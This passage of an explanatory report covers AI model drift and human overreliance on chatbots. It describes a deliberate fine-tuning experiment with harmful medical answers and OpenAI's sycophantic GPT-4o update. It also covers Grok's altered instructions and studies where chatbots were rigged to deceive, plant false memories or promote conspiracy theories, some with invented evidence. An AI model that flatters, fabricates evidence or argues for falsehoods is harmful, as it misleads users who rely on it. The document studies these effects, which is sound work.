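Kaplan tested whether the method could detect a known change by fine-tuning small open models on 6,000 medical questions, with some of the correct answers replaced by subtly harmful ones. When three-quarters of the answers were harmful, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning switched on scored within 1 point of a version trained only on correct answers on the questions about resources and influence. With reasoning off, it gave the desired answer 30 points less often. It also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% when it reasoned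 first. A provider that tested only the reasoning mode would have missed a large change. Because Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, the experiment shows what the method can detect but not how often commercial models drift.

### Ability and behavior

The best-known early study of drift shows how easily a test can mislead. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. Many people took the results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

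The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured changes in behavior, which aren't necessarily losses of ability. The first version of the mathematics test asked whether numbers were prime, and all of them were. A model that switched from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no" would therefore drop from a very high score to a very low one, even if it could never recognize primes. The code test failed answers that put formatting marks around otherwise working code.

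The objection is good, but the changes could still do harm. Someone who asked GPT-4 whether a number was prime could have got a right answer in March and a wrong one in June. The mistake was to interpret a change in the model's usual answers as a general decline. Testing numbers that weren't prime as well would have distinguished the two.

Other tests check only whether a model's answers have changed, not whether they have become better or worse. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the first word or word fragment of its reply. They repeat this, average the probabilities and compare the averages over time. In experiments with small open models, this method could detect a single step of further training. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in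 *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send a model a fixed set of prompts and compare its full answers over time, which also works when a provider doesn't reveal probabilities. If such a test detects a change, a tester can then run a slower test of accuracy or bias.

### What repeated tests have found

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 access points to models, run by ten companies, for more than four months. At six of these companies, the rate of likely changes ranged from 0.8 to 2.2 a year for each access point. They did not try to identify the causes, which could be anything from new weights to new chips. Their method works only where a company reveals word probabilities, so these rates may not apply to the chatbots that most people use.

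Facchini tested whether a change of this kind can alter a model's biases. Facchini asked models to act as an investor and decide how much money to put into a startup, varying the founder's name and university but not the business pitch. In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini sent 5,400 such requests to the same dated version of GPT-4.1, using identical prompts.

The model favored founders from elite universities both times, but the effect shrank from d = 0.47 to 0.37. The advantage of founders with French names over those with White American names fell from 0.30 to zero. To gauge the noise, Facchini repeated the test five weeks later and found that the effect of an elite university was almost unchanged, at 0.38. The nine effects Facchini measured had changed significantly when tested together (p = 0.005), but no single one passed the strictest test, which allowed for the nine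 comparisons and for having only 36 founder names. The model's pattern of bias had therefore very probably changed, but it's less certain which biases did. Facchini also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed the model itself or the way it was delivered.

In two newer models, over the same five weeks, the effect of an elite university rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini treats only the change in Claude as robust. The effect in GPT-5.6 Sol had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run, so Facchini treats the fall as instability.

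Huang put the same moral dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 and got different results, although the model's weights were supposed to be fixed. Anthropic says in its documentation that it doesn't update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, but that the systems that deliver the model can cause minor differences. With reasoning off, the effect of the order of the answer options fell from 0.18 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect. The effect of asking whether the model "opposes" an action instead of "approves" of it was 0.273 both times. The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas involving vets, and it no longer reasoned before answering when Huang requested low reasoning effort.

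The halving of the option-order effect is based on only 11 matched groups of questions, so its size is imprecise, although two larger comparisons found similar falls. Huang found no notice of the change and couldn't identify the cause. A smaller order effect is, if anything, an improvement, but a tester who had tracked only the approve-or-oppose effect would have concluded that nothing had changed.

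Changes can also be large enough to affect how a chatbot treats a troubled user. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two rounds of a test that scores long conversations for negative behavior, such as sycophancy, and positive behavior, such as pushing back. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behavior as positive. In October, the model offered under the same name showed more positive behavior than negative, by a similar factor. Different teams ran the two rounds, so a difference in method could have contributed. But GPT-4o scored about the same both times, so method is less likely to explain the whole reversal.

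### Changes that providers have acknowledged

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. As explained earlier, training on approval can produce this kind of agreement.

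Someone who asked ChatGPT about quitting a job on April 24 and again on April 26 could have received doubts the first time and encouragement the second. The name was the same, so they would have had little reason to suspect a new version. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had already had five major updates since its launch. The April update became notorious because its flattery was so obvious, but users would have been much less likely to notice an update that made the model slightly too confident about drug doses.

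Changing a chatbot's hidden instructions is even quicker, since it requires no training. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, reached users of the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In May, for example, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, which made the change easy to spot. An instruction to favor one side whenever a user raised the topic would have been harder to notice.

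Providers announce some changes in advance, but mainly to developers, in changelogs and technical documentation that a user asking about her blood pressure has no reason to read. Facchini found that the notice they promise before retiring a standard model ranges from none to six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral had promised six months and gave three. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. According to OpenAI's documentation, its infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model.

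### Answers that go out of date

Knowledge can go stale without any change to the system. A model that learned about blood-pressure treatment before the 2025 guideline came out can describe the old advice accurately and still be wrong about the current advice. If 5% of the facts that people ask about change each year, a model whose training data are two years old will have outdated answers to

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

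of their questions, even if it learned everything perfectly. The 5% is only an illustration. Country capitals almost never change, while benefit rates may change every year and the death toll of an earthquake every hour.

Repeating fixed questions doesn't reveal that a model's answers have become outdated, because an unchanged model gives the same answers. The answer key can become outdated too. A tester who still used a key from early 2025 would mark a chatbot right for naming Francis as pope and wrong for naming his successor. Testers have to update the key before each round and separately count the answers that changed and the answers that became outdated.

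A provider that keeps a model fixed protects users from unannounced changes but leaves them with older knowledge. Replacing the model usually brings newer knowledge along with unfamiliar errors. Web search can supply recent facts to an old model, but only if the system searches and picks a current page. In the tests described earlier, some chatbots presented outdated policies as current even with web access.

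### From a changed answer to a false belief

People learn how far to trust a chatbot partly by checking its answers, but the provider can later replace the model they checked. Suppose someone checks 20 answers, finds them all correct and from then on checks only one in ten. The provider then installs a version that is wrong 10% of the time on her kind of question. In the next 100 answers she will get about ten errors and catch about one of them.

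Users often have good reason to carry their trust over to a new version, because models have become more accurate on the whole and successors share some of their predecessors' habits. Facchini found that every model favored founders from elite universities in every run with the original pitch, but the size and form of the effect varied. DeepSeek's older model mainly gave such founders more money, while its successor mainly funded them more often. A user who had learned to correct the amounts would have missed the newer model's main bias.

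A system can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. Google's move to Gemini 3, for example, made its AI Overviews more accurate but harder to check. This helped people who had learned to rely on the answers but hurt those who had learned to rely on the links, and there was no notice on the page that checking had become harder.

Outdated answers mislead because a chatbot writes a two-year-old fact in the same fluent present tense as a new one, with no date to show its age. The outdated answer is more convincing if the chatbot was right about the same subject last year.

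No one knows how often this happens to real users. The drift studies described here tested models, and none measured whether people's trust or beliefs lagged behind a change. The closest evidence comes from experiments by Vicente and Matute, in which people kept making the same errors as a simulated AI after the researchers had switched it off. Users may therefore keep repeating an old version's mistakes after the system has been corrected.

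An experiment could test directly whether users' trust in an assistant carries over to a less accurate version. Researchers would give one group an accurate assistant and replace it partway through with a less accurate one, without telling them. A second group would use the less accurate assistant from the start. If the first group accepted more of that assistant's wrong answers than the second group did, the difference would measure the trust carried over from the earlier version. Telling a third group about the replacement would show whether a notice is enough to make people start checking answers again.

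## What people do when the AI is wrong

Overreliance means following an AI answer that is wrong. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting an answer that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure the two, defines appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. Someone who accepts 80% of an assistant's wrong answers and 80% of its right ones isn't telling them apart at all, even if the assistant is right often enough that she does well on average.

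A chatbot's real errors come at unpredictable moments, which makes it hard to study how people respond to them. Experimenters therefore plant errors or pick questions that a model is sure to get wrong.

### Puzzles with a rigged assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

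In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone, and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

People opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers, a gain of 25 percentage points, and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, a loss of 14 points (Shaw and Nave report 15).

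The 80% figure overstates the damage. Suppose people consult the assistant on 100 puzzles and it is wrong every time. They follow it on 80 and solve at most the other 20. Working alone, they would have solved about 46, so with the wrong advice they get about 26 fewer right, not 80. The assistant also gave the wrong answers that people tend to reach on their own, so some of those who "followed" it had probably already thought of the same answer.

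Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer uncritically "cognitive surrender", and they count every wrong answer a person took from the assistant as an instance. But their data can't distinguish someone who would have given the same wrong answer anyway from someone who never thought about the puzzle. Their headline effect size, a Cohen's h of 0.81, compares puzzles where the AI was right with puzzles where it was wrong. Using the same formula to compare each with working alone gives about 0.52 for the help from right answers and 0.29 for the harm from wrong ones.

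People with the assistant rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those working alone. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because people with the assistant solved about 51% of the puzzles overall and those working alone solved 46%. But the gap between confidence and accuracy was larger with the assistant, at 26 points rather than about 20. People who happened to face more puzzles with a faulty assistant were not significantly less confident.

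In the second experiment, 485 people could use the assistant on every puzzle but one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Shaw and Nave expected the time limit to increase reliance on the AI, but people with the limit opened the chat about as often as those without it (50% of puzzles versus 54%) and followed wrong advice about as often (72% versus 75%). The limit mainly made people less accurate. On the puzzle without AI, it lowered the success rate from 46.9% to 32.6%. People with the limit who used the assistant at least twice still solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right, more than people without the limit solved on their own, but only 12.1% when it was wrong.

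The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether rewards and feedback would help. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% versus 87.6%). They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, not just less trusting of the assistant.

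| Condition | Solved alone | Solved when the AI was right | Solved when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Yet paid participants still did 19 points worse with a wrong assistant than alone, compared with 12 points worse for unpaid participants. This difference could be chance, because each person in this experiment attempted only one puzzle alone. Still, pay and feedback helped people at least as much when they had no AI, and there is no sign that they reduced the harm from a faulty one. Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so we can't tell which made people more selective.

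### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded only whether people were right or wrong. Outside an experiment, people can also decline to answer, which protects them from acting on a false belief. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice affects that choice.

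Participants in the experiments received six questions about visual details in films, such as Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* and the color of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Online text rarely mentions such details, so a language model is likely to make them up. The model used, Step 3.5 Flash, answered incorrectly almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer, and half of them could also ask the AI.

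In Study 1a the model answered live, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later studies reused its wrong answers from Study 1a. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In Study 4 the advice appeared automatically beside every question.

| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
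|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2, when no money was at stake, the share of wrong answers rose from 55% to 89%. Of that 34-point increase, 16 points came from fewer "I don't know" answers and 18 from fewer right answers. Some people must therefore have dropped an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for one the model had made up.

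Average confidence in Study 2 rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it. The drop in "I don't know" answers can explain little of this rise. Even if everyone who answered "I don't know" without AI had rated their confidence at zero, the rest would have averaged only about 36.

Having money at stake helped a little. In Study 2, people with money at stake asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for those without, and got more answers right, but they didn't say "I don't know" significantly more often. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that people had forgotten the payment rule, so in Study 3 the researchers repeated it with every question. "I don't know" answers then rose by about 6 points among people with AI and 9 points among those without. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of the stakes on how often people said "I don't know",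 but they found no evidence of this in any of the three studies.

The remaining overreliance was costly. At these payment rates, answering pays only if you are more than 50% likely to be right. Based on the figures for Study 2, the average person without AI would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions and the average person with AI about 38 cents, while someone who said "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

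Study 4 suggests that advice can have this effect even when people don't seek it. Without stakes, people who were automatically shown the AI's answer said "I don't know" 1% of the time, about as often as those who could choose whether to ask in Study 3. An AI summary above search results also appears without people asking for it.

Sensible delegation could explain why people stopped abstaining. Marcoccia and colleagues rule it out because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. For someone who has no idea what color the turtle is and believes that chatbots are usually right, copying the answer is a reasonable bet, even with 10 cents at stake. The cases where people gave up a right answer are better evidence of overreliance, because those people had something besides the model's advice to rely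 on.

The experiments also don't show whether people stop answering "I don't know" because the advice comes from an AI or because they are given any answer at all, since no group got the same wrong answers from a person. Newer chatbots would have misled people less. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, they were often right on the other questions, though all three failed on the hardest one, about a character's car.

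### When people could have checked

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) studied people who could check answers without leaving the experiment. The 917 participants each answered nine questions, three at a time, about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the Titan submersible disaster. Every answer was in one of three videos on the screen. Some participants got videos of under a minute, and others got videos of one to five minutes.

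One group had only the videos. A second also had an assistant, based on Gemini 3 Flash, that could access the same videos. A third had the same assistant, but in the last round the researchers told it to give plausible wrong answers, and over 90% of its answers in that round were wrong.

AI saved people about 10% of their time with short videos and 25% with long ones. Its effect on accuracy depended on whether they had watched the part of the video with the answer. The ranges below span the results for short and long videos.

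| | Helpful AI | Deceiving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Watched the relevant part | +3 to +7 points | −5 to −9 points |
| Did not watch it | +27 to +35 points | −29 to −32 points |

People chose whether to watch the relevant part of the video, so those who did may already have been more careful. The AI also affected that choice. People watched the relevant part for about 75% of the questions when they had no AI, but for only 40% when they had the deceiving assistant and long videos.

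As a result, the overall loss can be larger than the loss in either row of the table. Across both video lengths, people without AI watched the relevant part 75% of the time. If they did so at the same rate for the long videos, they got about 77% of the questions right. People with the deceiving assistant got about 43% right, some 34 points lower. They lost points partly because the assistant gave wrong answers and partly because having an assistant made people stop watching the source.

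A few people became suspicious. With short videos, people asked the AI and then watched the relevant part for 8% of answers when the assistant was helpful and 16% when it was deceiving. With long videos, the figures were 10% and 14%. But average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in every condition, including among people who had seen only the deceiving assistant's answers.

By then the assistant had answered two rounds of questions correctly, so people had good reason to trust it. The experiment is close to the test of carried-over trust described earlier, but it had no comparison group that used the deceiving assistant from the start.

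### Is it rational to follow the AI?

If an AI is usually right, following it is usually sensible. Shaw and Nave accept this, writing that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy when the system is statistically superior. Their first experiment allows a rough test. Let p be the probability that the AI is right. Having it adds 25 points to a person's accuracy when it is right and takes away 15 when it is wrong, so the net gain is

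25p − 15(1 − p) = 40p − 15

This is zero when p = 15/40, or 37.5%. An AI that is right half the time should add 5 points, which matches the experiment. One that is right 90% of the time should add 21 points.

An AI assistant that is right less than half the time could still improve people's results, because they solved only 46% of these puzzles alone. Someone who copied every answer would match that score if the AI were right 46% of the time. The actual break-even point is lower because people rejected wrong advice somewhat more often than right advice.

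Chatbots easily meet that standard on most subjects. Google's AI Overviews, for example, answered 91% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. On this argument, a person who follows AI answers without much thought will form more true beliefs than if she relied on her own judgment.

But the same calculation, the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, gives results quite different from 37.5% in other settings.

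| Setting | Gain when the AI is right | Loss when it is wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, first experiment | 25 | 15 | 37.5% |
| Puzzles, third experiment, no pay or feedback | 26 | 12 | 31% |
| Puzzles, third experiment, pay and feedback | 17 | 19 | 53% |
| Short videos, relevant part not watched | 27 | 29 | 52% |
| Long videos, relevant part not watched | 35 | 32 | 48% |

The better people do alone, the more accurate an AI must be to help them. Paid participants solved 64% of the puzzles without help, so they had less to gain from a good assistant and more to lose from a bad one. An accountant who gets 95% of tax questions right would do worse by copying an AI that gets 90% right. The comparison also assumes that the alternative to the AI is no help. Most people could use a search engine or ask somebody, and in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, people who used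 their normal methods did better than those with a chatbot.

The formula also assumes that people would treat a reliable AI the same way as one that is wrong half the time, which is probably false. In the video experiment, people went straight to the AI more often with each round. Following an assistant more often increases both the benefit when it is right and the harm when it is wrong.

Both research teams that rigged an assistant also chose what its errors would look like. Shaw and Nave used the tempting wrong answer to a trick question, and Møller and colleagues asked for plausible falsehoods. Real errors may be easier to notice, such as a link that leads nowhere, or harder, such as a slightly wrong dose.

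Errors also differ in cost. Suppose that losing a right answer does k times as much damage as gaining one does good. The break-even point is then

p = 15k/(25 + 15k)

The threshold is 37.5% when k is 1, as before, 86% when k is 10, and just over 98% when k is 100. An AI that is right 90% of the time exceeds the first two thresholds but not the third.

Finally, whether to follow an AI's answer depends on how likely it is to be right about the question at hand. A model might be right 90% of the time in general but almost never about the details of film costumes. Someone who follows it because it is usually right would then do well on average but get almost every question about costumes wrong.

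### Telling the wrong answers apart

If an AI is right 90% of the time, then by the formula its errors lower people's accuracy by an average of 0.1 × 15, or 1.5 points. People who spotted every wrong answer and worked those questions out alone would raise their accuracy by only that much. As AI improves, each check becomes less likely to find an error. Someone who checks 100 answers from a model that is right 99% of the time should expect to find only one error, so it would be understandable if she stopped checking.

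But if she can't tell which answer is wrong, she can't save her effort for the cases that matter. The AI presents a mistake about the turtle and a mistake about a drug interaction in the same confident prose. If something warned her that an answer might be wrong, she could follow the AI most of the time and still avoid its worst errors.

People seem to be poor at noticing when the AI is wrong. Without pay and feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants followed right advice only 6 to 13 points more often than wrong advice when they had unlimited time. In the third experiment, which recorded confidence for each puzzle, people were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right. With pay and feedback, the gap between following right and wrong advice grew to about 35 points. People can therefore do better when they have a reason to try and are told how they did, at least on puzzles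 they can solve.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn that an assistant is unreliable. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant.

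When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the first chatbot and 48% for the second. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive without feedback, even though the second had given four wrong answers in a row.

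Feedback didn't always protect people, either. In the first experiment, participants saw a chatbot get four questions wrong, and 61% of them still adopted its answer to the last question, which they had been unsure about. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Participants realized that this chatbot was often wrong, but they couldn't tell whether it had been mistaken or someone had instructed it to mislead them.

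Jones and colleagues point out that everyday questions rarely come with a known correct answer to check against. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, a rejected job application can have many causes, and some questions about history or relationships never get a final answer. People can also misjudge a chatbot when things turn out well. If the woman with high blood pressure takes lisinopril and her readings fall, she will probably trust the chatbot more, even though it cited a trial that doesn't exist.

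Some people already trust AI too little, so reducing trust in it would not by itself solve the problem. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that novices tend to follow poor advice while experts tend to reject good advice. For example, experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

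In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI whose advice was always sound, without learning whether they had chosen well. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice as the experiment went on. The decline was smaller when the AI advised on only some of the decisions, apparently because they found it tiring to weigh its recommendations against their own judgment every time. People who didn't consider themselves experts tended to accept less advice when the AI advised selectively. Selective advice could therefore help a financial adviser accept more good recommendations but lead one of her clients to ignore advice he needs.

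## How false statements persuade in conversation, and what corrects them

A chatbot usually gives some support for a wrong answer. The woman's chatbot gave a journal and a year for the trial it invented, and it could have invented details about the patients if she had asked. Researchers have measured how much more persuasive a reason, a friendly tone or repetition can make a false statement.

### Wrong labels and wrong reasons

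In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw a reason from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had prompted to complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because". The table shows average ratings after the feedback, calculated from the paper's regression results.

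| Headline | Correct label | Wrong label | Correct label with reason | Wrong label with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.68 | 2.39 | 1.61 | 2.64 |
| True | 3.62 | 2.61 | 3.77 | 2.36 |

The wrong label alone caused most of the change in ratings. Compared with a correct label, it raised ratings of false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered ratings of true ones by 1.01. Adding a reason to the wrong label moved ratings about a quarter of a point further in each direction, enough to make people rate the false headlines higher on average than the true ones.

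In a parallel test with 610 people and trivia statements, a wrong "true" or "false" label moved ratings by 1.2 to 1.4 points, and adding reasons had no significant further effect. People may have had so little other information that the label alone was enough to sway them.

A reason can be false and still be logically valid. Suppose a false headline says that a city has banned bicycles. "True, because the council outlawed all cycling in May" would prove the headline if the reason were correct. "True, because many cyclists ignore red lights" would not prove it even if the reason were correct. For false headlines that the AI called true, invalid reasons led to ratings about 0.23 points lower than valid ones did, which cancels nearly all of the effect of adding a reason to the label. (The paper's coefficient of −0.35 is larger because it measures this effect compared with the effect of flawed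 logic in honest explanations.) For true headlines that the AI called false, flawed logic made no significant difference.

Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to spot logical flaws. This might help against the weakest reasons, but a valid argument from an invented fact, such as a trial that never took place, has no logical flaw to spot.

The paper's title says that deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones, and they did move ratings by 0.29 to 0.40 points more. This doesn't show that falsehoods are inherently more convincing, because people probably judged many of the headlines correctly before they saw any feedback. An honest explanation would then mostly confirm their view rather than change it.

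People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions whose obvious answer is wrong, did not resist the wrong explanations significantly better than others. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic usually gave false headlines lower ratings, but most of that advantage disappeared when the AI gave a reason for its wrong label.

### A friendly tone

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational style makes false health information more credible. Their 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a list and got a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. According to McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), people found the more conversational version more credible, even when it made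 absurd claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. The researchers' explanation is that a chatty reply weakens people's usual expectation that machines lack a human touch.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied the effect of a chatbot's warmth when people could check its answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. The warm answers had the same content as the neutral ones, but began with "Amazing question!" and included emojis and an offer to explore the topic further. When the answer was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with it. Someone who would otherwise agree half the time would agree two-thirds of the time.

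Warmth probably makes people agree with a chatbot in general, not just when it is wrong. Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth had a significant effect only on agreement with wrong answers, but it raised agreement with correct answers by almost as much, and that result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). A general increase in agreement would also explain why warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, since half of the chatbot's answers were correct.

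### False details that become memories

A chatbot can also change what people believe they saw. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. Some went straight to a memory test. The rest first answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these mentioned the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

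Some people got these questions in a survey, and others got them from a supposed police chatbot that only asked the questions. A third group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4 that also commented on their answers. The researchers had instructed it to confirm answers that fitted the false details and to elaborate on them. If someone said yes to the question about the car, the chatbot confirmed the answer, mentioned the car again and explained why the detail could be key evidence.

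The table shows the share of the five false details that participants said they had seen.

| Source of the false details | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that confirmed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is an average of 1.82 false details out of five, although the paper sometimes describes it as the share of users the chatbot misled.

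The chatbot that only asked questions did not differ significantly from the survey, so chat alone made little difference. Adding comments raised the rate by almost 10 points. The comments confirmed the false detail, repeated it and added to it, so the experiment can't show how much repetition contributed. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which confirming feedback and repeated suggestions each increased false memories.

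The false memories lasted at least a week, but the gap between people who had talked to the confirming chatbot and the control group shrank from 25.6 points to 16.4 because the control group reported more false memories. One possible reason is that the first memory test asked about false details, such as a robber's tattoo, and so suggested them to people who hadn't heard them before. After a week, the chatbot group was still more confident in its false memories than the control group (1.12 against 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 3).

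Some of these participants may have deferred to the chatbot without remembering what it suggested. One told the chatbot they weren't sure that any robber had a tattoo. It replied that this didn't match its records, and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo. The participant may have come to remember one or may have assumed that the police knew better. The researchers counted any answer on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale as a false memory, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations, though either would be harmful in a witness statement.

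Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, studied a situation closer to everyday use. They had 180 people read a news article, and some then read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. In the misleading versions, the AI mixed small falsehoods with facts from the article. People who discussed the article with the misleading chatbot had more false memories than those who read the misleading summary. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, adds that the misleading chatbot group also remembered the fewest true points. The experiment had only 36 people in each group and tested them immediately, so it can't show how large the difference is or how long it lasts.

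### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

In a longer conversation, a model can also answer a person's doubts. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes two experiments with 2,190 Americans in which talking with ChatGPT weakened their belief in a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the same method can strengthen such beliefs.

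In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory. A typical conversation lasted five to ten minutes. The researchers allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. Their automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

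| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o without the accuracy instruction was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. Its standard safeguards made no significant difference, because it followed the instruction to promote a theory in 97% of conversations. In the first experiment, however, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion.

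Promoting a theory didn't require many false claims. About 23% of the relevant factual claims that standard GPT-4o made for the theories were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. Yet Claude raised belief more than Gemini did. A model can select suggestive facts and leave out the context, much like the chatbot in the spiral model that reported only true headlines. In each of the first two experiments, belief rose by about 11 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

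In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the rise in belief by almost two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it did not try to, and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, it rose by roughly 8 points, which was 64% of the rise without the instruction. By these figures, weaker arguments account for more than half of the reduction, although Costello and colleagues say the instruction worked largely because the model stopped complying.

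GPT-5.2 behaved much like this even without an accuracy instruction. It tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14 points on average. A capable model can therefore have safeguards of this kind, but the other three developers' models, tested at the same time, didn't have them.

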